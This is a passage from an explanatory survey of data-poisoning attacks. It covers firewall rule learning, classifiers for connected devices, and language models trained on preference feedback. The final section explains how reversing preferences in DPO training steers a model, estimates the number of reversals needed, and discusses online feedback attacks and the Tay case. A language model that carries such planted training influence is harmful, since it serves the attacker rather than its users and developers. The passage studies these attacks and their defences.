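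A rule learned from clean traffic blocked all ten attacks tried on the username field of a test application. The next table shows how quickly this protection disappeared when the system learned without checking which traffic to trust. The numbers of malicious requests are calculated from the 990 honest ones in the training data.

| Share of malicious requests in training data | Approximate number | Attacks admitted afterwards |
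|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The anomaly detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed was far harder to shift, because it averaged its examples and legitimate traffic kept moving the average back. If a single appearance adds a character to a list of permitted characters, later legitimate requests without that character don't remove it.

The poisoned username rule blocked none of the 15 legitimate values in the test, so users would have had no reason to complain. On another application, the rule for the free-text comment field admitted 30% of the attacks even with clean traffic, because legitimate comments and malicious requests use much of the same punctuation.

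WAPP's defence checks, among other things, whether similar requests come from many addresses over many hours. It also permits a special character only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it. If honest users never type that character, an attacker would have to supply at least 90% of the values to get it accepted. With the defence on, the system blocked every attack on both fields at poisoning rates up to 10%, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test.

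The defence worked better on a dataset of more structured requests, where turning on all seven of its checks reduced the share of attacks admitted from 35% to 9%, while the system blocked 2% of legitimate requests. An attacker who spread the poison over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours still failed to add the desired character in all 20 tests. All these results come from test applications and simulated traffic, so they show that the learning method has a weakness, but not how often real firewalls have it.

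### Classifiers for connected devices

In Nwokoye and colleagues' study of traffic from connected devices, discussed earlier, the attacker changes randomly chosen examples and needs no knowledge of the model. The table shows accuracy when the attacker mislabels 40% of the training examples.

| Classifier | Clean data, no defence | 40% false labels, no defence | 40% false labels, adversarial training |
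|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 15.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 7.6% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |

Adversarial training made four of the five classifiers worse.

A second attack left the labels unchanged and added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. With noise in 40% of examples, the defence helped two of the five classifiers, raising Leveraging Bagging's accuracy from 60.7% to 90.4% and Streaming Random Patches' from 89.2% to 93.3%. With noise in every example, Leveraging Bagging scored 94.2% without the defence and 93.6% with it. More noise thus did less harm to Leveraging Bagging, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the particular run. Measuring how much the defence contributes would require repeated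 runs with different random seeds.

### Language models that learn from feedback

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In offline training, the developer uses a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand, while in online training the model keeps learning from new feedback. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed an attacker who reverses some of the preferences in a fixed set.

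They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the preferred answer without first building a separate reward model. For a simplified language model with fixed features and adjustable weights, reversing a given preference changes the gradient by the same vector whatever the current weights are. The spam filter from the first section shows why. A correct label raised the weight of "prize" by 0.027, and a false one lowered it by 0.073. The two updates differ by 0.1, the step size. A different starting weight would change both updates but not the difference between them.

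In a fixed dataset, these changes simply add up. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at the model the attacker wants. The attacker has to find preferences whose reversal adds up to $-g$, so that training settles at that model. In the simplified setting, the number of reversals must be at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO that scales the effect of each preference. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no set works. Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods and tested them on artificial data and on features from a public collection of human preferences. These tests support the theory for the simplified model, but do not show how many reversals a full language model would need.

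The calculation does not carry over directly to a model that learns continuously. Reversing a preference still changes the current update by a known amount, but later updates depend on the resulting model, so the attacker has to trace the effect through those updates, as in the gradient attacks on streams. A user who gives false feedback also can't choose the most useful preferences from a complete dataset, but they could test each new version of the model and adjust the next round of feedback.

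How much that helps depends on how often the developer updates the model. If the developer collects feedback for months and trains on it once, users can't respond to the result until the next training run, so the attack is close to the fixed-dataset case. With daily updates, users can respond every day. Even then, an attack may be impractical, because the attacker's feedback may be a tiny share of the total and the developer may filter it.

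Zhang and colleagues give the chatbot Tay as a real example of users corrupting a system through their interactions with it. Shortly after its release, a group of Twitter users deliberately taught it racist and misogynistic remarks. This shows that people will try to misuse a system that learns from them in public. But neither Tay, nor the experiments on fixed preferences, nor Bose and colleagues' certificates for a linear reward model establish that the optimised attacks in this section would work on a modern language model. The risk of a planned, step-by-step attack on language models that learn from live feedback is therefore an inference from simpler learners.
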